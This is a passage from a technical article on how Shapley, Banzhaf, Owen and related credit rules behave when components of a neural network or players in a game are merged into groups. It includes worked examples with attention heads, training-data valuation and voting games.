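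The formula treats the three players alike, so it gives the same result whichever two merge. Merging two components can change the credit of a component outside the pair by as much as it changes the pair's own credit, and in a game with three players the two changes are always equal in size.

### Conditions for a zero gap

A merged group's credit equals the sum of its members' credits if every interaction with a nonzero dividend either lies entirely within the group or contains at most one of its members. Several conditions in the literature are special cases of this one.

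Besner (2021), in *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value*, studies players that do not interact. Two players are disjointly productive if each contributes the same amount to any coalition whether or not the other is present. Besner shows that this holds exactly when every set containing both has a dividend of zero. Merging two such players gives the new player the sum of their credits and leaves every other player's credit unchanged. The same is true of merging a larger group if every two of its members are disjointly productive. The positions within one layer of the attention-flow game are an example of such a group.

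A group can also have a zero gap when its members interact strongly with each other but not with anything outside. Besner (2021), in *Disjointly productive players and the Shapley value*, an earlier version of the same work, calls such a group a dummy coalition. Each combination of its members adds a fixed amount to performance, regardless of which other parts are intact. Equivalently, every set that contains both members and non-members has a dividend of zero. The total credit is then v(A) whether the group is treated as one player or as separate players. For example, two neurons that duplicate each other have no gap if nothing else in the network affects what they contribute.

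Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove a version of this result for a complete partition of a model's input features. The credit of each group equals the sum of its features' credits if two conditions hold:

- The model's prediction is a sum of separate functions, one for each group of features.
- The features in different groups are statistically independent.

Their setting needs the second condition because v(S) is the expected prediction given the features in S. If features in different groups were correlated, knowing one group would change the expected contribution of another. When both conditions hold, each feature's credit also depends only on combinations within its own group, which greatly reduces the computation. Jullum and colleagues report that the two kinds of group credit generally differ when the conditions fail.

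A group's credit equals the sum of its members' credits for every partition under a weaker condition, that no interaction involves more than two components. A group receives the whole dividend of an interacting pair if it contains both components, and half if it contains one, whether credit is computed for the group directly or summed over its members. Only interactions among three or more components can therefore create a gap, and pairwise interactions create none even if they are strong and cross every group boundary.

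Whether such interactions exist depends partly on how performance is measured. Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 1.5 points when three heads are ablated, and each head adds 1 point to the right answer. If performance is the right answer's margin over the wrong one, relative to the fully ablated network, each head receives 1 and any pair receives 2, which equals the sum of its members' credits. If performance is accuracy, the network answers correctly only when at least two heads are intact. Each head then receives 1/3, but a merged pair receives 1 instead of 2/3. The heads do the same thing in both cases, but the threshold in the accuracy score creates an interaction among all three.

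### When merging raises a group's credit

Flores and colleagues call a group's gap its profitability because it measures what the members gain or lose by acting as a unit. In *On Merge Properties of the Shapley Value*, Derks and Tijs (2000) looked for games in which players can merge without losing credit, including two classes that arise in telecommunications. Their general condition, as Flores and colleagues state it, is that every set of players with a positive dividend either lies inside the group or shares at most one player with it.

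When the condition holds, every interaction that joins two or more members with an outsider has a zero or negative dividend, so no term in the gap formula can make the merged credit lower than the sum of the members' credits. The second layer of the three-unit network meets the condition because the only positive dividends belong to the interactions xy and xz, each of which contains just one unit from the layer.

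The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the bottleneck network with nine units, any one of which is enough, x and any three units have a dividend of +1, so the layer fails the condition. Merging the layer still raises its credit by 2/5, because the negative dividends outweigh the positive ones.

Flores and colleagues also calculate what a group gains by absorbing one more member. The increase in merged credit has two parts:

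- the new member's Shapley value in the game with the existing group removed
- the average interaction between the new member and the existing group, weighted by how often each combination of outsiders returns between them.

In the three-unit network, z would receive 1/2 if y were removed. The average interaction of y and z is −1/6. Adding z to y therefore raises the credit by 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, from 1/6 to the layer's merged credit of 1/2.

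Because of the interaction term, the components with the highest individual credits may not form the group with the highest merged credit. Flores and colleagues show this with a graph of nine nodes, in which a hub connects two centres and each centre has three other nodes attached. A coalition scores 1 if it has at least two nodes and they are all connected through one another, and 0 otherwise. The table compares two pairs.

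| Pair | Member sum | Merged credit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two centres | 0.772 | 0.500 | −0.272 |
| The hub and one centre | 0.747 | 0.668 | −0.079 |

The two centres have the highest individual credits, at 139/360 each, against 130/360 for the hub. The centres cannot connect to each other without the hub, so when they are merged, the pair and the hub split the credit equally. A centre and the hub are connected directly and depend less on the remaining nodes, so they earn more credit as a pair than the two centres do. Choosing the two nodes with the highest individual credits therefore does not give the most important pair.

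Within the same game, some groups can have more credit than the sum of their members' credits, and others less. Flores and colleagues estimated credits for people in the network behind the Bali bombing, scoring each connected coalition by the relationships within it. The top-ranked person had a credit of 0.358, the third-ranked 0.032 and the fourth-ranked 0.012. Merging the first and fourth gave a credit of 0.392, about 0.02 more than the sum of their separate credits. Merging the first and third gave 0.350, which was 0.04 less than the sum, and that pair ranked 15th. The top-ranked person already had all of the third-ranked person's direct contacts.

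That last pair also received less credit than its stronger member did alone. Flores and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a monotonic game, where restoring a player never reduces performance. The Bali network game is not monotonic, because adding a person with no link to the others disconnects a coalition and reduces its score to zero. Neural networks need not be monotonic either, since ablating a component sometimes improves performance. Adding components to a group may therefore lower its merged credit.

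### The corresponding formula for single ablations

Many studies compare the damage from ablating a group with the summed damage from ablating each member alone. The difference between these resembles the gap between the group's credit and the sum of its members' credits, but different interactions contribute to each.

Ablating A removes the dividend of every set that A touches, so each dividend counts once in the group's effect. This is the weight that Marichal and colleagues derive for the loss v(N) − v(N∖A). Ablating the members one at a time counts d(T) once for each of the k members of A that T contains. The difference is therefore

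group effect − summed effects = −Σ (k − 1) · d(T), summed over all T that touch A.

An interaction with only one member in A again has no effect. But the formula does not depend on m, the number of outsiders, so interactions wholly inside the group also count. For example, two neurons that duplicate each other and interact with nothing else have a Shapley gap of zero, but their single-ablation difference is positive because ablating either one alone does no damage, while ablating both does.

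The three-head games show how far the two comparisons can diverge. The table again treats a and b as the group.

| Heads required | Summed effects of ablating a and b separately | Effect of ablating both | Difference | Shapley gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1/6 |
| Any one | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Any two | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1/3 |

When any one of the three heads is enough, the duplication between a and b contributes +1 to the single-ablation difference and the interaction of all three heads contributes −1, so the difference is zero. The Shapley gap is not zero, because only the three-way interaction affects it.

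An example from Kępczyński and Skibski has the opposite pattern. Players A and B together produce one unit of a good, C and D together produce another, and no other combination adds anything. Each player has a Shapley value of 1/2. All interactions are pairwise, so every merged pair receives its member sum of 1. Removing any one player loses one unit, so the summed effects are 2 for both A and B and A and C. Removing A and B together loses one unit, while removing A and C together loses two. The single-ablation difference is therefore −1 for A and B and zero for A and C. Kępczyński and Skibski argue that A and C may be the more important pair because removing them does more damage. Neither the merged credit nor the member sum reflects this difference, since both are 1 for each pair.

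The two comparisons also scale differently with group size. An interaction involving 100 members of a group and one outsider has a weight of −99 in the single-ablation difference but only −0.49 in the Shapley gap. Without the outsider, the weights are −99 and 0. The opposite signs that Mishra found in groups of 100 neurons therefore show that the neurons interact, but they do not determine the size or sign of the Shapley gap.

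## Whether another credit rule would avoid the problem

The gap arises because the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the players, however many there are. A rule that split dividends differently might make a group's credit always equal the sum of its members' credits, but it could not also keep two of the Shapley value's basic properties.

### Three requirements that conflict

Suppose a credit rule is to meet these requirements:

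1. Efficiency: the credits add up to v(N) at every grain.
2. Symmetry: players with the same effect in every combination receive equal credit at every grain.
3. Zero gap: every group's merged credit equals its member sum.

Suppose a network works only when units a, b and c are all intact. As separate players the units are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 1/3. The zero-gap requirement gives the merged pair of a and b the sum of their credits, 2/3. But after the merger the only players are the pair and c. The network needs both, so they are also interchangeable, and symmetry and efficiency give each of them 1/2. The pair can't have a credit of both 2/3 and 1/2, so no rule can satisfy symmetry, efficiency and the zero-gap requirement together.

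The argument doesn't use additivity or the null player condition, so it also covers rules that have little in common with the Shapley value, such as dividing v(N) equally among the players whatever they contribute. A rule might avoid the problem by using information from outside the merged game. That game doesn't record how many units the pair contains, so a rule can't treat the pair differently from c without such information.

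*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses the same numbers to criticise paying providers of training data by Shapley value. Two providers are both necessary, so each earns 1/2. If one divides its data between two accounts, and the model needs the data from both accounts, its payment rises to 2/3. With k accounts it earns k/(k + 1), so its gain approaches 1/2 as k grows. Burnat and Davidson prove that exact Shapley payments cannot rule out gains from such false names, even if every coalition scores either 0 or 1. The three requirements extend that conclusion to every efficient and symmetric rule.

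### Harsanyi's paradox and the "right to talk"

The economist John Harsanyi described this conflict in 1977 in his work on bargaining. He noticed that when several players bargain as one unit, their position against the remaining players tends to get worse. Besner reports that Harsanyi said this holds for every efficient and symmetric solution. The result became known as the joint-bargaining paradox, or Harsanyi's paradox, because people usually form unions and cartels to gain strength.

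Chae and Heidhues (2004) explained the paradox by saying that players who merge trade several "rights to talk" for one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines the right to talk as the right to make a proposal. In the bargaining procedure that Vidal-Puga starts from, each group first agrees on a proposal from one of its members. A random draw then selects one group's proposal to put to the others. If every group has the same chance, a member of a large group is less likely to make the selected proposal than a player who bargains alone.

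Vidal-Puga makes each group's chance proportional to its size, so every individual has the same chance again. The paper applies this new procedure to a three-person economy in which two traders bargain as a unit. When the traders have different information, each of the two expects 109/96 alone and 108/96 as part of the unit under the old procedure. Under the new procedure, each expects 112/96 as part of the unit. This removes the paradox from the example, but the zero-gap requirement still fails because the pair now gains 6/96 by merging instead of losing 2/96.

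Components of a network are restored in some order, although they don't make proposals. When the network needs a, b and c, the last unit restored gets all the credit. If a and b are separate players, they fill two of the three places, so either a or b is last in 2/3 of the orders. Merging them leaves only two places, and the merged unit is last in half of the orders.

### The Banzhaf value: giving up efficiency

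The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions over all combinations of the other players, giving every combination the same weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all S that do not contain i.

This is player i's expected contribution when each of the other components is intact with probability 1/2. Each member of T receives d(T)/2^(|T| − 1), because the rest of T is intact with probability 1/2^(|T| − 1). If two members of T merge, T has one player fewer, and the merged player receives d(T)/2^(|T| − 2). This equals the sum of what the two received before, so the gap of a pair is zero in every game.

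Game theorists call this property 2-efficiency. Besner credits Lehrer (1988) with using it to characterise the Banzhaf value. Probabilistic values are rules that take weighted averages of marginal contributions. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), the Banzhaf value is the only probabilistic value with 2-efficiency, just as the Shapley value is the only efficient one.

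The table applies the Banzhaf value to the three-head games and merges heads a and b.

| Heads required | Member sum of a and b | Merged credit of a and b | Credit of c, before and after | Total credit, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4, then 1/2 | 3/4, then 1 |
| Any one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4, then 1/2 | 3/4, then 1 |
| Any two | 1 | 1 | 1/2, then 0 | 3/2, then 1 |

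Under the Banzhaf value, the pair's credit is the same in every row. The merger changes only c's credit, and therefore the total. Under the Shapley value, the total is fixed, so the other players gain whatever the pair loses.

That side effect also makes the rule fail for groups of three. Suppose a network needs four units, a, b, c and d, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1/8. Merging a and b gives the pair 1/4, which is the sum of their credits, but it also raises c from 1/8 to 1/4. Merging the pair with c then gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, although a, b and c originally had a total of 3/8. Burnat and Davidson derive a general formula for a network that needs two players, one of which is split into k parts that are all necessary. The split player's total Banzhaf credit changes by k/2ᵏ − 1/2, which is zero for two parts and negative for three or more.

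The same steps show that any other symmetric rule, efficient or not, can have a zero gap for every group only if it gives no credit to any unit of this network. Let f be the credit of each of the four units when they are separate. If a and b merge, the pair must get 2f for the gap to be zero, and by symmetry c and d must also get 2f each. If the pair then merges with c, the new player must get 4f. Merging a, b and c in one step produces the same player in the same game, but that player must then get 3f. The two results agree only if f = 0.

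For large groups, the Banzhaf gap can be proportionally larger than the Shapley gap. In the earlier network of 12 necessary heads, merging six of them divides their total Shapley value by 3.5 but multiplies their total Banzhaf value by more than five, from 3/1024 to 1/64. Interactions wholly inside a group can also create a Banzhaf gap. If three units work only together and interact with nothing else, their Banzhaf values add up to 3/4, but they receive 1 as a single player, while their Shapley total is 1 either way.

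Rescaling the Banzhaf values so that they add up to v(N) restores efficiency but brings back the conflict. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) shows that when a decision needs all n voters and k of them merge, the merged voter's rescaled value is 1/(n − k + 1), the same as its Shapley value.

Rescaling can even make absorbing a smaller partner more valuable than absorbing a larger one. In one of the paper's examples, voters have weights 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and a proposal needs a total weight of 9. The first voter's rescaled value becomes 0.400 if it absorbs the other voter of weight 3, and 0.412 if it absorbs the voter of weight 2. Before rescaling, the corresponding Banzhaf values are 1/2 and 7/16, so the larger partner is worth more.

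*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* recommends 2-efficiency for settings where players can form subgroups, such as federated learning in which several clients combine. This is reasonable for a single merger of two players, but the guarantee for pairs doesn't help with a transformer layer, which has many more than two components.

### The Union Shapley value: removing members in turn

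In *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, Kępczyński and Skibski (2026) assess a group by removing its members one at a time. The group's Union Shapley value is the sum of its members' Shapley values, each calculated in the game that remains just before that member is removed.

The order of removal makes no difference. A dividend d(T) disappears as soon as the first member of T leaves, and that member's share of it is d(T)/|T|. The Union Shapley value of A is therefore

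Σ d(T)/|T|, summed over all T that touch A.

Each interaction counts once, however many of its players belong to the group, whereas the member sum counts it once for each of them.

Kępczyński and Skibski motivate the rule with their game of two separate pairs, in which A produces only with B, and C only with D. For every group of two, the member sum and the merged credit are both 1. Under sequential removal, A takes its credit of 1/2 when it leaves. B can then produce nothing, so the Union Shapley value of A and B is 1/2. C can still produce with D after A leaves, so the value of A and C is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

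The difference can change which group ranks first. Suppose producing one unit requires players 1 and 2, and producing another requires players 3, 4 and 5. Among groups of two, the member sum and the merged credit both rank players 1 and 2 first, with a credit of 1, and give players 1 and 3 a credit of 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The Union Shapley value ranks players 1 and 3 above players 1 and 2, with 5/6 against 1/2. Kępczyński and Skibski describe the best group of a given size as the one whose removal damages the game most, but they measure damage by the fall in Σ d(T)/|T| over all remaining sets, not by the fall in performance.

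The Union Shapley value meets neither the efficiency requirement at coarser grains nor the zero-gap requirement. Suppose a network needs components a, b and c to achieve a performance of 1. Component a has a value of 1/3, and b has a value of 0 once a is removed, so the pair has a value of 1/3. Adding c's 1/3 gives a total of 2/3 instead of 1. The whole network, treated as one group, also has a value of 1/3. Kępczyński and Skibski require efficiency only for single components. Their rule helps a researcher choose components to remove together, because it discounts overlap between them, but its group values are not shares of a total.

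### Weighting groups by size

Symmetry gives the pair and c equal credit because the merged game leaves out the pair's size. The weighted Shapley value can account for size. It divides each dividend, positive or negative, among the players in proportion to weights the researcher chooses. *The Axiomatic Approach to Three Values in Games with Coalition Structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) studies versions in which each group's weight is its number of members.

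Weighting each group by its size avoids the problem in the original example. If a network needs a, b and c, and a and b are grouped as a pair, the pair has weight 2 and c has weight 1, so the pair receives 2/3 of the credit and c receives 1/3. In any network that needs all of its units, each group receives credit in proportion to the number of units it contains.

The weights widen the gap if any one of the three units is enough. In the merged game, the pair and c each have a dividend of 1, and together they have a dividend of −1. The pair takes 2/3 of the negative dividend, which leaves it with a credit of 1/3. Its member sum is 2/3 and its unweighted merged credit is 1/2, so the weights double the gap from 1/6 to 1/3.

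Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga cite a result by Kalai and Samet that explains the failure. If the members of each group can achieve nothing unless they are all intact, the group's member sum equals its credit under size weights. If any one member can do the work of its whole group, the member sum equals the group's size-weighted credit in the dual game, in which a coalition's score is the performance lost by ablating it. The two cases differ because, when units are restored in a random order, a large group tends to start working late if it must wait for its last member to return, but early if it needs only the first.

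The table compares both kinds of weighting in the three-head games.

| Heads required | Member sum of a and b | Merged credit, no weights | Merged credit, size weights | Merged credit, size weights in the dual game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Any one | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Any two | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each kind of weighting corrects one row but makes another worse, so a researcher would have to know how a group works internally before choosing a weighting. No weights can help in the last row. There, c is a null player in the merged game, so any efficient rule that gives null players nothing must give the pair 1, while symmetry among the three separate heads gives a and b only 2/3 together. The zero-gap requirement therefore conflicts with the null player condition in the merged game, even if the rule need not be symmetric in that game.

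Size weights also credit a group for members that do nothing. Suppose success in a game requires both players 1 and 2, and player 3 never affects the result. If players 2 and 3 form a group, its weight is twice that of player 1, so it receives 2/3, although its members' separate Shapley values add up to 1/2. Vidal-Puga's bargaining procedure gives 7/12 to player 2 and 1/12 to player 3, even though player 3 contributes nothing.

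Both works defend the idea with Hart and Kurz's example of a negotiator who has to consult a spouse, which means the other side must convince two people. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga add the example of the Basque parliament elected in 2001, where a party with three seats joined the government even though it could not turn any losing combination of parties into a winning one.

These considerations don't apply to ablation experiments, where a component can affect the result only by changing v. If a network needs only two units and a researcher groups one of them with 99 idle neurons, size weights would raise that group's credit from 1/2 to 100/101.

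### Applying symmetry only to the members

The remaining option is to calculate Shapley values for the smallest parts and define a group's credit as the sum of its members' values. The gap is then zero by definition, and the credits are efficient at every grain. Symmetry holds among the smallest parts but not among groups, so a pair can receive 2/3 and c 1/3 even though the pair and c have the same effect in the merged game.

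Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, argue for this rule as a way to value training data. Their smallest parts are data points, and the score of a set of points is the performance of a model trained on it. They require the following of a group's value:

- Null player: a group receives zero if no subset of its points ever changes performance.
- Symmetry: two groups of the same size receive equal credit if their points match one to one, so that exchanging any matched subsets never changes performance.
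- Linearity: if the performance measure is a weighted sum of two measures, so is the group's credit.
- Efficiency: the credits of the groups add up to the performance of the model trained on all the data.
- Faithfulness: a group receives the same credit in every partition that contains it.

The member sum is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms. If every point is its own group, the axioms reduce to Shapley's conditions, so every point receives its Shapley value. Merging the points of one group while leaving the others separate doesn't change the other points' credits, by faithfulness. By efficiency, the merged group then receives the remaining credit, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values. By faithfulness again, the group keeps that credit however the other points are grouped.

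The null player and symmetry axioms are necessarily weaker than the usual ones for merged players. When any two of three heads are enough, head c adds nothing to the merged game but still receives a credit of 1/3 under the faithful rule, because it can help a or b individually. In the network that needs all three heads, the symmetry axiom does not apply to the merged pair and c, because they differ in size.

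Basteck and Huettner (2023) show in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* that the member sum has another advantage when the list of players is fixed. The sum of the members' Shapley values stays the same if someone reassigns performance among the subsets of a group without changing the group's own score or what outsiders add to any of those subsets. In one of their examples, a company measures how many sales come from search, display and email advertising. Crediting 12 sales to email alone, instead of to email and search together, doesn't change the combined credit of email and search.

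The protection fails if the reassignment also reduces what display advertising adds to email by 12, because the combined credit of email and search then rises by 2. Equal division is the only efficient and symmetric rule that also prevents such gains, but it ignores what each player contributes.

### Shell companies

Lee and colleagues developed their rule to stop data owners from profiting by splitting up. When each owner counts as one player, an owner can distribute its data among subsidiaries and collect more in total, which they call a shell company attack. They prove that splitting a group raises its expected total credit under two conditions. The data points must be independent draws from one distribution, and the expected performance U(s) of a model trained on s points must satisfy

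U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0.

Economists call this condition prudence. It means that the interaction between two data points increases as more data are added, for example because the points become less redundant. The condition holds if each additional point halves the remaining shortfall in performance.

For three interchangeable heads, the expression at s = 0 is the dividend of all three together. By the gap formula, splitting a pair raises its credit when that dividend is positive, so the two results agree. The theorem doesn't establish that splitting a layer or module generally raises its credit, because the components of a trained network are not independent draws from one distribution.

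Lee and colleagues tested the effect on the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, which they fine-tuned on 30 logos from each of four brands, Google, Sprite, Vodafone and Starbucks. They divided credit according to how readily the model produced a set of generated logos. They then split Google's and Sprite's images into subgroups of 20 and 10 for each brand. When the subgroups' credits were added together, Google's and Sprite's total shares were higher than before the split, and the other brands' shares were lower. For images generated from a request for a Vodafone logo, Google and Sprite each received more credit than Vodafone.

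The faithful shares stayed stable, as the definition guarantees for exact values. The merged credits moved far enough to put the wrong brands first, which is the more informative result. But the test was small, because each sample took nearly 30 hours to compute. Lee and colleagues therefore used only two samples for each average in their estimate.

In a second experiment, which had no attacker, Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict the progression of diabetes, using data on 442 people. They grouped the training data in seven ways, by sex, age, body mass index or combinations of these, and for each grouping added up the credits of all groups in the same age category. The young, middle and old categories each ranked first in at least one grouping under these merged credits, while the young category always ranked first under the faithful rule. The merged credits in this experiment were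 exact, so sampling error can't account for the changes in ranking.

### The need for agreed smallest parts

The faithful rule makes credit independent of how the parts are grouped, but not of how finely they are divided. Suppose a network needs a, b and c, and each receives 1/3, so a and b together receive 2/3. If c turns out to consist of two units and the network needs both, each of the four smallest parts receives 1/4. The combined credit of a and b falls to 1/2, although neither has changed. The faithfulness axiom doesn't exclude this, because it applies only to different partitions of the same list of points.

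Training data often have a natural smallest unit, such as one image, but researchers have not agreed on the smallest part of a neural network. Even with data, an owner can change the list of units by adding copies. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a group could take credit from others by duplicating their most valuable points, and suggest removing duplicates before calculating credit.

Burnat and Davidson define the units as part of their method. They link data items that are identical or very similar, treat each resulting cluster as one player, and use a standard representative of the cluster so that additional copies don't affect training. In tests on synthetic classification tasks, providers who submitted copies or near-copies under several names earned 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times that payment with clustering. But similarity can't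 link accounts that hold entirely different parts of one owner's data, so detecting that kind of split requires other evidence, such as account records.

Lee and colleagues take the smallest parts as given, and Burnat and Davidson construct larger ones based on evidence of similarity. In both cases, something other than the credit rule determines the size of the parts.

### Allowing a gap in one direction

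A weaker requirement is that the gap always have the same sign, rather than be zero. *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) calls a rule merging-proof if a group's merged credit is never more than its member sum, and splitting-proof if it is never less. Either property would help in studying networks, because a group's merged credit would then set a lower or upper limit on its member sum.

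A rule with both properties has a gap of zero. Knudsen and Østerdal prove that no efficient and anonymous rule has both, where anonymous means that the rule ignores the players' names. Their proof uses only convex games, in which a player's contribution never shrinks as more players join.

A credit rule can have either property separately. Dividing v(N) equally is merging-proof when v(N) is positive, because merged players receive one share instead of several. Giving everything to the players with the highest individual scores is splitting-proof in games where separate coalitions never lose by combining and the core is not empty. The core is the set of divisions of v(N) that give every coalition at least its own score. But neither rule measures contribution sensibly. Equal division gives idle components as much credit as necessary ones, and the other rule can give a necessary component nothing.

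Knudsen and Østerdal therefore ask what is possible for anonymous rules that always choose a division in the core.

| Games considered | Merging-proof core rule | Splitting-proof core rule |
|---|---|---|
| All games with a non-empty core | Impossible | Impossible |
| Convex games | Possible | Open question |
| Convex games in which every player has a positive score alone | Possible | Possible |

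One of their counterexamples is the three-unit network in which x needs either y or z. Because x and y succeed together, a core division must give them the whole credit of 1 and leave z with 0. By the same reasoning, x and z leave y with 0, so x gets all the credit. After y and z are merged, success requires both x and the merged unit, so an anonymous rule gives each of them 1/2. Merging therefore raises the combined credit of y and z from 0 to 1/2, three times the gain under the Shapley value.

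For convex games, the merging-proof rule is the Dutta-Ray solution, which selects the most equal division in the core. The Shapley value is neither merging-proof nor splitting-proof, even for these games. In one of Knudsen and Østerdal's examples, four interchangeable players score 1, 3, 6 or 9, depending on how many are present. Each player has a Shapley value of 9/4, but a merged pair receives 14/3, which is 1/6 more than the two players' separate values combined. In another example, any one player scores 1, any two score 2, and all three score more than 3. A merged pair then receives less than the two players would separately.

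Convexity is also a demanding condition for a neural network, because it rules out redundancy. In the three-unit network, z raises performance by 1 if only x is intact, but adds nothing if y is also intact. The game is therefore not convex, so Knudsen and Østerdal's positive results for core rules do not apply to it.

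## Owen values: sharing credit among groups and then within them

The member sum adds up the credits of a group's members to get the group's credit. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in *Values of games with a priori unions* (1977), instead gives each group its merged credit first and then divides that credit among the group's members. The credits of a layer's heads therefore add up to the layer's credit, but each head's credit depends on how the researcher has grouped the network.

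Suppose a network has three heads. Heads a₁ and a₂ form group A, and head b is a group of its own. Three combinations have nonzero dividends: d(a₁) = 12, d(a₁b) = 12 and d(a₁a₂b) = 36. Head a₁ therefore scores 12, either alone or with a₂. Heads a₁ and b together score 24, and all three heads score 60. Every other combination scores 0.

| Rule | a₁ | a₂ | Total for A | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, three separate heads | 30 | 12 | 42 | 18 |
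| Shapley value, A as one player | – | – | 36 | 24 |
| Owen value | 27 | 9 | 36 | 24 |

Treating A as one player lowers its credit by 6. Under the Owen value, a₁ and a₂ each bear half of that loss.

### Three equivalent definitions

*A New Procedure to Calculate the Owen Value* (Giménez and Puente, 2017) describes the Owen value as two rounds of Shapley values. The first round divides v(N) among the groups in the quotient game. The second divides the credit of each group A among its members, using an internal game. In this internal game, the score of a subset T of A is the credit T would receive in the first round if it replaced A. T acts as a single player, the other groups stay whole, and the rest of A is absent.

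If a₁ stands in for A, the only other player is b. Head a₁ adds 12 if it returns first and 24 if it returns second, so it receives the average, 18. If a₂ stands in for A, it receives 0, because a₂ and b score 0 without a₁. The whole group receives its merged credit of 36. These three credits are the scores in the internal game. There, a₁ adds 18 if it joins first and 36 if it joins second, which averages 27. Head a₂ adds 0 if it joins first and 18 if it joins second, which averages 9.

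The second definition uses the orders in which parts can be restored. As Rozemberczki and colleagues explain, the Owen value averages a player's marginal contributions only over orders in which the members of each group are next to each other. Four of the six orders meet this condition here.

| Order of restoration | a₁ | a₂ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂, b | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| a₂, a₁, b | 12 | 0 | 48 |
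| b, a₁, a₂ | 24 | 36 | 0 |
| b, a₂, a₁ | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **27** | **9** | **24** |

The Shapley value also counts the two orders in which b returns between a₁ and a₂. The Owen value leaves them out, so b is the last head to return, and therefore completes the interaction worth 36, in half of the orders instead of a third.

Collecting the orders that share a marginal contribution gives the following formula for a member i of A:

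Owᵢ = Σ [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] · [ |S|! (|A| − |S| − 1)! / |A|! ] · [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ].

The sum covers every set R of groups other than A and every subset S of A that does not contain i. Here m is the number of groups, and Q contains all the members of the groups in R. The first factor is the probability that exactly the groups in R return before A. The second is the probability that, within A, exactly the members in S return before i.

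The third definition divides the dividends. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give it as

Owᵢ = Σ d(T) / [ g(T) · |T∩A| ], summed over all T that contain i.

The Owen value splits each dividend d(T) equally among the g(T) groups with members in T, then splits each group's share equally among its members in T. In the example, a₁ receives all of d(a₁), and a₁ and b receive 6 each from d(a₁b). Group A and head b receive 18 each from d(a₁a₂b), and A's share is then split equally, giving a₁ and a₂ 9 each.

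The definitions agree because both divide d(T) equally among the groups that T touches, then equally among T's members within each group. When groups return as blocks, the last member of T to return receives all of d(T). Each group that T touches is equally likely to contain that member, and within the group each member of T is equally likely to be last. In the two-stage construction, a subset U of A that stands in for A receives d(T)/g(T) from every T that has members in A, all of them in U. The internal game then divides each of these amounts equally among those members.

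The Owen value equals the Shapley value if every group has one member, or if all the components form one group. It also equals the Shapley value if no interaction involves more than two components, because the Owen value splits a pair's dividend equally whether or not the two components share a group.

### Why the members' credits add up

The members' Owen values add up to the credit their group would receive as a single player, which game theorists call the quotient game property. It follows from the dividend rule. If T touches A, each of the |T∩A| members of A in T receives d(T)/[g(T) · |T∩A|]. Their shares add up to d(T)/g(T), which is what A would receive from the same interaction if it were merged into one player. Adding these amounts over every T that touches A gives the merged credit.

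We can also prove this using the orders in which the parts return. When A's members return one after another, the intermediate scores cancel in the sum of their contributions, leaving v(Q ∪ A) − v(Q), the marginal contribution of A as a whole. Since the groups return in random order, the average of this contribution is A's Shapley value in the quotient game.

This does not contradict the result that no efficient and symmetric rule has a zero gap, because under the Owen value, grouping heads can change their credits. If a network needs three interchangeable heads, a, b and c, and a and b share a group, the Owen value gives 1/4 to a, 1/4 to b and 1/2 to c. The credits add up at both levels because the rule no longer treats interchangeable heads in different groups equally.

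### Equal credit for groups of unequal size

Owen proved that only one rule satisfies five conditions. Three are Shapley's efficiency, additivity and null player conditions. The other two replace symmetry, in the form that Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, state:

- **Symmetry within groups:** two members of the same group receive equal credit if they have the same effect in every combination of players.
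- **Symmetry between groups:** two groups receive equal total credit if they have the same effect in every combination of groups.

These conditions allow players with the same effect to receive different credit if they are in different groups, as a voting game from Giménez and Puente shows. Seven voters have weights 50, 21, 20, 19, 13, 9 and 3, and a proposal needs a total weight of at least 68 to pass. Voters 2, 3 and 4 have slightly different weights but the same effect in every combination. If voters 2, 3 and 5 form a group, any two of voter 1, voter 4 and the group can pass a proposal, so each of the three receives 1/3. Voter 4 is on its own and receives the full 1/3, while voters 2 and 3 split their group's 1/3 with voter 5 and receive only 5/36 each.

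Symmetry between groups also applies regardless of how many members each group has. Suppose a layer works only with all 12 of its heads and its MLP block. If the heads form one group and the MLP block another, each group receives half of the credit, so each head receives 1/24. The Shapley value would instead give each of the 13 parts 1/13. Weighting groups by size would restore the equal shares here but fails in other games.

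Researchers can choose groups specifically to compare them as equals. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) studies a model that predicts electricity load from past load and other inputs. It uses the Owen value to give past load the same standing as each other input, and then divides the credit for past load among seven days. A network's layers are not chosen to divide credit, so a researcher who uses them as groups needs a separate argument for treating them equally.

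Alternative sets of axioms do not provide that argument. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya object that additivity is mathematically convenient but does not express fairness. They replace additivity and the null player condition with marginality, which makes a player's credit depend only on its own marginal contributions, but they keep symmetry between groups.

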